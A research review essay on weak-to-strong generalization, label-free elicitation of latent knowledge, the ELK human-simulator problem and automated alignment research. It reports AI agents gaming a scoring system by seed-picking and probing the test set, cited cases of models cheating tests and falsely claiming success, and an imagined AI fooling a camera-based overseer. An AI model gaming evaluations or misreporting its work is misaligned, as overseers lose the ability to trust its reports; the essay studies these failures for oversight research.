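An outside tool can supply information the model lacks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds tool-based checks to the majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 45.9% to 48.8%. The relative gains on MATH-500 were largest on the hardest problems, where the model's votes are least reliable.

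### Wrong answers and outranked concepts

Sharpening resembles the salience condition in that both depend on what the model already prefers. But sharpening depends on the model's preferred answer to a particular question, while salience is about which concept the model most readily uses to sort a whole dataset. A model might sort solutions by correctness more readily than by anything else, making truth highly salient, and still make the same mistake on one problem 60% of the time. Voting on that problem would tend to reinforce the wrong answer.

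According to Wilson and colleagues, isolated slips like this tend to cancel out across a varied set of questions. Errors may not cancel out when they occur because another concept is more salient than the intended one. If a model gives the popular answer instead of the true one, its mistakes all follow the same rule, and training on more questions of that kind could strengthen the rule.

Confidence rewards are even less specific than voting. Intuitor prompts the model to solve a maths problem, but its reward measures only how sure the model is of each token. Voting requires the final answers to match, so it is hard to apply to tasks such as writing a helpful reply, where two good answers rarely have the same words. A reward model like the one Wen and colleagues trained can cover such tasks because its prompt specifies the quality to judge, although the model may still apply a different concept.

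Canavan and colleagues' maths problems, which include a professor's guess, would be a good test of how salience affects this kind of training. If enough of a model's answers match the guess for it to win the vote, the wrong labels will all match the professor's guess. Training on those labels should then make the model defer to the professor more often, even on problems it could previously solve.

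## Experiments with weak, easy or few labels

People who can't label a task reliably usually know something about it. Their labels may be right more often than wrong, they may be sure of the easy questions, or they may have time to check a few hard ones. If a model already has the intended concept, this limited supervision might be enough to elicit it.

### A small model as the supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a small language model in place of an unreliable human. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset with golden labels, then had it label the other half. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels, and fine-tuned another copy on golden labels to get the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

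$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

One of their side experiments tested object recognition in photographs. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A probe on a much stronger vision model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so the PGR is 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A probe on a somewhat weaker vision model reached 63.7% with correct labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's, for a PGR of 58%. The second student was less accurate but has the higher PGR because the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling was only 7.1 points, compared with 18.3 for the first. Neither vision model was pretrained with labels, so the students' advantage over AlexNet must have come from what the models had learned from images alone.

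The main experiments, from 2023, used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An added confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
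| Preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the text of the responses |

A student that perfectly reproduced the weak labels would have a PGR of zero, so it is surprising that the student beats its supervisor at all. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already represents the task, so the weak labels only have to elicit it. In EleutherAI's account, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior in favour of the truth. EleutherAI's replication used Llama 3 8B as the student and a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that the models had not already mastered.

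On this account, enough weak labels should overcome the prior, much as seven labels could overcome 20 bits in the earlier example. The original experiments fit this prediction. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved and then got worse during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR on the language benchmarks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires golden labels.

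### Which errors the student copies

The student's accuracy depends on the pattern of the supervisor's errors as well as their number. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on a set of science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. They then used equally accurate labels from a probe that could read only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce every error. The student hardly improved on these labels.

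In another experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's view as conspicuous as possible. They added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to each question, according to the weak label, and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The questions and weak labels were the same as before, so the student was presumably just as capable, but it now had an easier way to predict the labels. Alice's opinion had a similar effect on label-free probes, which suggests that weak labels do little to prevent a conspicuous feature from being learned in place of the intended concept when the labels agree with that feature.

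Without that sentence, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. A small language model's mistakes may be hard to learn because they follow no pattern that helps a larger model predict text. A student might copy popular misconceptions more readily, since they do follow such a pattern.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Let $f$ be the student's probability that an answer is correct, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f_t$ the student's own verdict, which is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

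$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for departing from a target. The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f_t$. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels shaped the student's predictions before those predictions counted for much in the target.

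Suppose the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training makes the student slightly more confident in the answer even though the supervisor gives it a low probability. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

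The same arithmetic can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the student sorts political statements by leaning and gives a true statement a probability of 0.3, while the supervisor correctly gives it 0.9. The target is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0 = 0.225$, so the student moves further from the truth. The added term strengthens whatever concept the student is using by the time $\alpha$ becomes large, whether or not that concept is truth. If the weak labels haven't moved the student to the intended concept by then, doing so later will be hard.

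Burns and colleagues also set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch counts as correct, which assumes balanced data like theirs. If 90% of the answers were correct, at least 40% of the student's verdicts would be wrong. They note that unbalanced data would need a different threshold, calculated from the weak labels.

EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the loss helps at the model sizes it tested, where the original effect was also small. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, which would happen by chance about once in 75 tries. But a test that accounts for the size of the differences was not significant ($p = 0.135$), so the loss probably did much worse on some of the other datasets. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. After many rounds, the team would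 expect the student to learn whichever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept has nothing to do with the task.

### Making a concept more salient

Burns and colleagues tested whether weak labels change a concept's salience. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on golden labels averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning on golden labels averaged 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting a probe with golden labels, accuracy was 78%, which closes 60% of the gap. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

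This result is encouraging, but it measures how readable a concept is, and a readable concept can still be less salient than others. The researchers also probed only the last layer. A pretrained model may represent the right answer clearly in a middle layer but lose it in later layers, which compute the next-word prediction. Fine-tuning on any related labels might then only preserve the answer through to the last layer. Probing every layer before and after fine-tuning would show whether the concept had become more salient or had only moved to a later layer.

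Another experiment raised salience without labels. Before training the student on weak preference labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the bad responses, without indicating which ones people preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. They acknowledge a possible leak, since people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. The result still fits the view that salience depends on what a model has been processing as well as on what it knows. Developers could do the same for any task with plenty of unlabelled text, though the extra training might also make a rival concept more salient.

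### Agents that search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to train a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to predict which chatbot response people preferred, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

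The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the agents could invent methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues say the unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, says the team detected and disqualified such entries, but unlimited scoring could still have inflated the best result.

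The methods are quite informative about salience because most of them combine weak labels with the student's existing preferences. One, with a PGR of 0.93, fits a CCS probe to the student's activations and uses the weak labels to decide which side means "better". It then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. Another keeps the half of the data whose weak labels best fit the student's activations, for example because similar examples have the same label. This is similar to ICM, which looks for labels that predict one another.

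A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the pretrained model's prediction as a prior and the weak label as evidence. Suppose the weak label favours response B and the supervisor is right 60% of the time, while the pretrained model gives response A a 70% chance of being better. The weights are $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ for A and $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ for B, so the method changes the label to A. If the pretrained model favours A by only 52% to 48%, the weights are 0.21 and 0.29, so the method keeps the weak label. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability for each example without golden labels, then refines the labels in two rounds of training.

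This method can correct labels only if the pretrained model has a fairly strong opinion, and the opinion had better be right. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the pretrained model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better prompt would have brought out stronger ones. (Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method that scored 0.97 was a different one.)

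The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, after the researchers had adjusted its settings. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but did worse than the supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the runner-up relies on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code. We would expect these failures from the salience condition, because a method that gets most of its information from the student's own preferences learns little where those preferences are weak.

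### Labels for easy questions

Accurate labels on easy questions are often easier to obtain than rough labels on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the optimistic case for training on them in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues had mixed results. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

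Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a harder case, in which the model itself gives wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of twelve datasets. As in the tests of VINC-S, the models learned to answer correctly for one character, here called Alice, and to make systematic errors for another, Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, the model accepts a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

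Their version of PGR measures how much of the gap a probe closes between the average AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers (0.53) and that of one that has learned Alice's (0.87). The best probe, which used contrast pairs and labels, reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap.

The labels did not determine this outcome. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe that predicted the output would have fitted the labels equally well. By the earlier calculation, each label gave zero bits for choosing between the two concepts. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth anyway, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, which they could identify using only Alice's easy questions.

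Unlabelled probes did worse when they had access to more of the data:

| Probe | PGR when fitted on Alice's easy questions | PGR when fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | 54% | 36% |

This result is discouraging because the appeal of label-free methods is that they can train directly on the hard questions. The full data mixed two characters and several levels of difficulty, which introduced other differences the probes could detect. Choosing easy questions that the model answers honestly is itself a form of supervision, and here it helped more than the additional data.

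Naming the concept also seems to have helped. With Mistral 7B and a single prompt wording for each dataset, probes fitted on all questions had a PGR of 23% for CCS and 35% for the principal-component method. With ten or more varied wordings, PGR fell to about −5% for both. When the researchers put the varied wordings into a standard format that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", PGR rose to 39% for CCS and 67% for the principal-component method. Other parts of the standard format may have contributed to this increase.

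Truth may be unusually easy to find in these models. They had recently learned to give correct answers for Alice, which probably kept truth prominent in their activations, and in most experiments the fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's PGR fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Easy labels are also less dependable when they come from a distant task. A probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons still sorted political statements by leaning, and adding such labels to CCS did not reliably help.

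### Few labels and few parameters

If a model already has an ability, a small change should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by limiting how many parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

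At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a course in arithmetic or science, but plenty for an instruction to use one ability rather than another. The researchers chose the parameters at random, which rules out the explanation that they had found a few special ones.

A small change to a model can still require many labels, since a developer may need thousands of examples to find good values for a hundred parameters. *Bits That Count* measures the information in the labels more directly, using the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues proposed. When a model already had an ability, a few bits, often from a single example, brought out a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

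Part of the early gain in such experiments may come from learning the format of the answer, as it did with random labels on the ICM benchmarks. Donoway and colleagues distinguish this from acquiring an ability. Learning the format still counts as elicitation, but it involves no choice between truth and a rival concept such as popularity.

### A threshold or a price

One could think of salience as a threshold above which weak supervision works and below which it fails, or as a matter of degree, with less salient concepts needing more labels to elicit.

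Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the best case for a threshold. In their mathematical model, the concept is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and training gradually turns the student towards it. They represent pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the concept, weak labels move the student closer until the supervisor's errors stop its progress. A student that starts in a random direction makes no progress even with correct labels, because its direction is almost at a right angle to the concept (typically within about a degree in 10,000 dimensions) and noise overwhelms the effect of the labels.

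They also trained students on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive stages of pretraining. On questions of helpfulness and harmlessness, students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did beat them, and performance then levelled off. The accuracy of a linear probe predicted the student's success well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on one dataset. This is partly to be expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations, so the two measurements differ mainly in whether the labels were correct.

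The threshold in the theory depends on Yao and colleagues' assumption that the number of labels is a constant multiple of $d$. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a related model to study how many labels are needed to learn a concept. A learner that starts from scratch needs roughly $d^{p-1}$ labels, where $p$ measures the concept's difficulty. If pretraining has already narrowed the search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions, the student needs about $s^{3/2}$ labels from the weak model. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs 1,000 labels instead of a trillion.

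A student with no head start therefore fails in Yao and colleagues' model because it needs more labels than it has. Awano and Suzuki assume that the student's examples lie almost entirely in the right subspace, and the error bound they prove is no lower than roughly the supervisor's own error. They therefore explain why the student can learn from few labels, but not why it surpasses its supervisor.

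More labels help only if they point to the right concept. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits. It proposes prompting the strong model with weakly labelled examples and having it write better labels. Later that year, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) showed that this refinement also leaves an error that more data won't remove. If the examples lead the model to the wrong concept a fifth of the time, a fifth of the new labels will follow that concept, however many questions it relabels. The paper also describes an idealized procedure that avoids the error but may be impractical for real tasks.

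The evidence suggests that the difficulty of eliciting a concept is a matter of degree. PGR varies continuously with the models and the task, performance rises smoothly with the number of trained parameters, and a few bits can bring out an ability that is already present. A concept the model lacks takes far more supervision, because the labels have to teach it. When every available label fits a rival concept equally well, no number of labels is enough unless the model happens to generalise to the intended concept, as it did with Alice and Bob.

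For any fixed number of labels, there is a threshold of salience below which a method can't elicit a concept. With no labels, a method can return the intended concept only if it is already the most salient one. The second most salient concept may need only a few labels, but nobody has yet measured how many are needed in the cases where label-free methods failed. Political statements whose leaning and factual correctness would give different labels would be a good place to start.

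## What the limit means for supervising tasks beyond human ability

If a model can judge some kinds of work better than people can, people could use its judgments in place of their own. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al.) describes two ways to do this. Developers could turn the elicited concept into a reward model and train another model against it, which would require a very robust concept. Or people could treat the model as an oracle and ask it one question at a time, such as whether a program contains a hidden backdoor. Both approaches rely on the idea that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked.

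A label-free method can supply these judgments only if the concept it finds is correctness. On tasks beyond human ability, the most troublesome alternative is that it finds what people would answer.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's equipment and considers many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show for each sequence and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. A video that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal looks good even if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

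To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent that the thief will tamper with the camera. The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train it on simple scenes where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. They give identical answers about the simple scenes, but when a thief makes the video falsely show the diamond in place, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

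If people mislabel even a simple scene, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistake. The arithmetic from the sun poems also applies here. Suppose a model's prior favours "what is true" over "what people would say" by 20 bits, and the model assigns 90% probability to each label following whichever rule applies. Labels on which the rules agree leave the odds unchanged. Each mistake the simulator predicts shifts the odds 3.17 bits towards it, so seven mistakes reverse the preference. If people make such a mistake on one question in a hundred, the reversal takes about 700 labels, and collecting more labels with the same error rate shifts the odds further towards the wrong rule.

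Random slips would not do this harm, because neither rule predicts them. The hard case is an error that most people make consistently. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained strong models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the models learned them much faster than a weak model's mistakes. With random errors, the models often kept improving throughout training. A popular misconception should be at least as easy for a language model to learn as a rule about length.

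Dropping the human labels removes this pressure towards the simulator but doesn't create any towards truth. Popular opinion can also satisfy CCS's consistency requirement, and people's opinions may be easy for a model to predict from one another, as ICM requires. Which concept these methods elicit then depends on salience.

Weak-to-strong training provides only limited reassurance. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but those supervisors were small language models, which the students had not learned to imitate in pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. When they wrote the weak label into the question, even the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the performance gap, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

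Researchers have looked for training objectives that would penalize the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter for answers that vary or are hard to predict. This might favor a translator, because a simulator would give the same answer to any two scenes that look alike to people, while a translator's answer would also depend on what the camera missed. But a reporter could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter could answer "safe" nine times out of ten and "gone" otherwise, so its answers would vary without containing any information about the thief.

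### How many features resemble truth

Collin Burns has argued that the problem is manageable because a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Representing whether an answer is true and whether people would believe it may help a model on an ordinary question, but representing what Bill Gates would think of the answer would rarely help unless the prompt mentioned him. A researcher could therefore search for one feature that behaves like truth, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they find no more. Picking the right one from a list of eight would take only three bits of information.

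Burns's position is closer than it looks to that of Farquhar and colleagues, who expect a long list because models have reason to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people. They are counting everything a model can represent, while Burns counts only the features it computes on nearly every question. A model could represent thousands of viewpoints and still use only two or three on a typical prompt. The experiments so far fit this fairly well, because Alice's opinion became a rival only when the prompt mentioned her. The list might be much longer for a transcript of a political debate.

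The length of the list of candidate features matters less than either side suggests. Even if the list had only two entries, "true" and "what a well-informed person would conclude", a researcher would need a question on which they differ and to which somebody knows the answer to tell them apart. The researcher could read the examples on which the two features disagree, but on a task beyond human ability, the wrong feature's answers would look more convincing.

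Correct labels have a related weakness. Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels record what people know, while the aim is to find what the model knows, and there is no well-defined way to establish that. If a probe disagrees with a reliable label, the probe may have found the wrong concept, or it may have found the right concept in a model that is mistaken. They leave open whether this problem is harder than the problems label-free methods face.

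### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Success on present benchmarks may also depend on what is in the models' pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that this data includes, in some form, simple science questions like those in their tests. It would therefore contain examples of people doing these tasks at the level the experiments try to elicit. A superhuman model's pretraining data could not contain superhuman answers. The model might instead acquire its knowledge indirectly, for instance through reinforcement learning, and such knowledge may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues call this difference pretraining leakage.

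They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the desired answer is a likely continuation of the text. If so, leakage is a particular concern for bootstrapped prompting and the original version of ICM, which get all their labels from prompts.

Using fresh test data only partly removes the concern. Wen and colleagues note that the data for their Claude assistant was certainly not in the model's pretraining text, which rules out memorized answers. But that text presumably included many helpful and unhelpful replies, along with people's reactions to them, so the model had ample opportunity to learn the concept.

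The image experiment in which AlexNet supervised stronger vision models is better evidence, because weak supervision brought out distinctions that nobody had named for the models. However, these distinctions were between kinds of objects, which people can see in a photograph. A question beyond human ability might be whether a new training method will make a model dishonest a year later, and it is much less clear that a model would represent the answer at all.

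ICM's result on predicting authors' gender comes closest to the superhuman case. ICM was about 80% accurate, while people were 60% accurate. This shows that a label-free method can elicit an ability that its users lack and so couldn't demonstrate. It also shows that ICM wasn't simulating those people, since labels that reproduced their guesses would have been only about 60% accurate.

But the annotators did little better than chance, so their guesses may have followed no common rule that a model could imitate. The human simulator is most dangerous when people are confident, in agreement and wrong. The task also suited a language model, because cues to an author's gender help it predict text. Wen and colleagues could score the result because the bloggers had reported their own gender, but no such record exists for a safety argument that nobody can evaluate.

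### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods are most useful where people have no correct labels to test them with. Their example is a monitor that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the monitor had learned to detect suspicious wording instead of illegal acts, it might still flag some real offences and appear to work until it missed one with catastrophic consequences.

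The problem is worse for missed cases than for false alarms. Investigators can examine the actions a monitor flags and will find out if most of the alarms are baseless, but they have no reason to look at the millions of actions it passes. Checking a random sample would help with common offences, but a sample of 1,000 actions would probably miss an offence that occurs once in 100,000.

Agreement between several label-free methods is a poor substitute for correct labels if the methods all return whatever is most salient, because they will then fail on the same tasks. Three methods that each return the wrong concept on 20% of tasks would all be wrong on fewer than 1% of tasks if their errors were independent, but on nearly 20% if they all returned the most salient concept.

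Using the elicited concept as a reward makes small errors more serious. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers that score highly, including rare ones whose high scores are wrong. Burns and colleagues list this among the things still to test, and their plan for aligning stronger models assumes either that elicited concepts will withstand such training or that a small amount of it will be enough. These studies also do not test models that deliberately hide what they know, which would be a further problem.

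### Comparing the safeguards

Researchers have suggested several ways to guard against eliciting the wrong concept. They work against different kinds of error:

| Safeguard | What it can help with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles, with people checking the interpretation | A request that leaves the concept unspecified | A rival concept that fits every case people can check |
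| Stress tests with known answers | Methods that follow a rival the testers thought of | A rival that nobody thought of |
| Trusted labels | Rivals that disagree with the labels | Rivals that agree with all of them |
| External checkers | Errors that people share | Anything the checker's rules leave out |

Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. ICM would label which of two responses better follows a principle, and developers would train a reward model on those labels. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended, perhaps with help from other models. A written principle helps when the concept is unspecified, because it can settle what the user wants. It helps less when another concept is more salient, as when Canavan and colleagues asked explicitly for factual correctness and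 mostly got political leaning. People would probably check the interpretation on cases they understand, and a human simulator also gives the right answers on those cases.

Stress tests are better at showing that a method fails than at showing that it works. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on data that imitates the intended use, but add that a method could pass all their tests and still fail on a real task for an unforeseen reason. If a method returns the right concept on 30 out of 30 test tasks, and those are a random sample of the tasks it will face, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. But the test tasks can't be a random sample, because the testers had to choose tasks with known answers.

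A few trusted labels can distinguish between rival concepts better than many ordinary ones, provided they cover cases where the concepts give different answers. Researchers can look for such cases in tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends these tasks for testing methods of supervision. A feature that tracks what most people believe would fail on them, but one that tracks what experts believe would pass, so the labels would not rule out the most dangerous rival.

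External checkers avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. In 2026, AI systems settled open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer program could check step by step. Such a program rejects a proof with an invalid step, even if the argument would fool every mathematician. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually far easier than following the proof.

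A proof checker could also provide labels that experts can't. If it accepts a proof that a widely believed conjecture is false, truth and expert opinion differ on that conjecture, and a researcher can see which of them a candidate feature matches. A feature chosen this way might not track truth outside mathematics, since a probe trained on comparisons of numbers sorted political statements by their leaning.

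Where a suitable checker exists, developers may not need to elicit the model's judgment. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong project, some agents that had to judge whether programs were correct wrote tests, ran the programs and used the results as labels, bypassing both the weak supervisor and the strong student. This was a sensible way to grade code, but it taught the researchers nothing about supervising work that has no such tests.

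### Who can grade alignment research

Much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has no such tests. AI agents already do some of this research, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how much of it anyone will be able to grade.

After their agents recovered nearly all of the performance gap on one dataset, Wen and colleagues concluded that automating research with a measurable outcome is already practical. They think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would extend this to problems without a measurable outcome, since people could act as the weak supervisor. In their view, the main bottleneck is becoming the design of evaluations that agents can't exploit. They report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with such ideas would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check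 if developers reward only results, and suggest training agents to make their work legible.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten problems with public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for small models. For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and had about 150 scored methods to choose from.

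Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks can measure them. They count eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the hard tasks will decide whether automated alignment works. The end product is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe to deploy. To make that estimate, someone has to judge how much an honesty test on today's models reveals about future ones, and then combine many such results. Ten studies that all depend on the same mistaken assumption are little better evidence of safety than one, though they may look much stronger. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, so an agent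 trained on it would produce work with errors that reviewers don't catch.

This resembles the human simulator's behaviour, since training rewards what convinces people. Models already misrepresent their work on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder. They also doubt that training on easier tasks will solve the problem. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns how models behave in those tests, which helps only if the tests measure honesty well. Later experiments usually expose a wrong theory in physics, but a wrong safety estimate might not be exposed until a dangerous model is deployed.

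Both sides accept that agents can make progress on tasks with a reliable score, but they disagree about whether the same methods will work on tasks without one. No experiment has settled this yet. Chen and colleagues report transfer to unseen benchmarks, which is encouraging, but those benchmarks also have scores. Bowkis and colleagues plausibly worry about undetected errors but don't estimate how common they would be.

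It could help to test agents, as they suggest, on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended. Researchers would know how each project turned out, but the outcomes wouldn't be in the training data. A label-free grader could judge early claims from these projects, and researchers could compare its verdicts with both the eventual results and what experts thought at the time. The informative claims would be those the experts had misjudged. If the grader's verdicts matched the experts' on most of these claims, it might be simulating them or might simply be unable to do better, and a labelled probe on the same claims would help to tell which. If its verdicts matched the eventual results, it would have shown some ability to grade research that people couldn't yet grade themselves.
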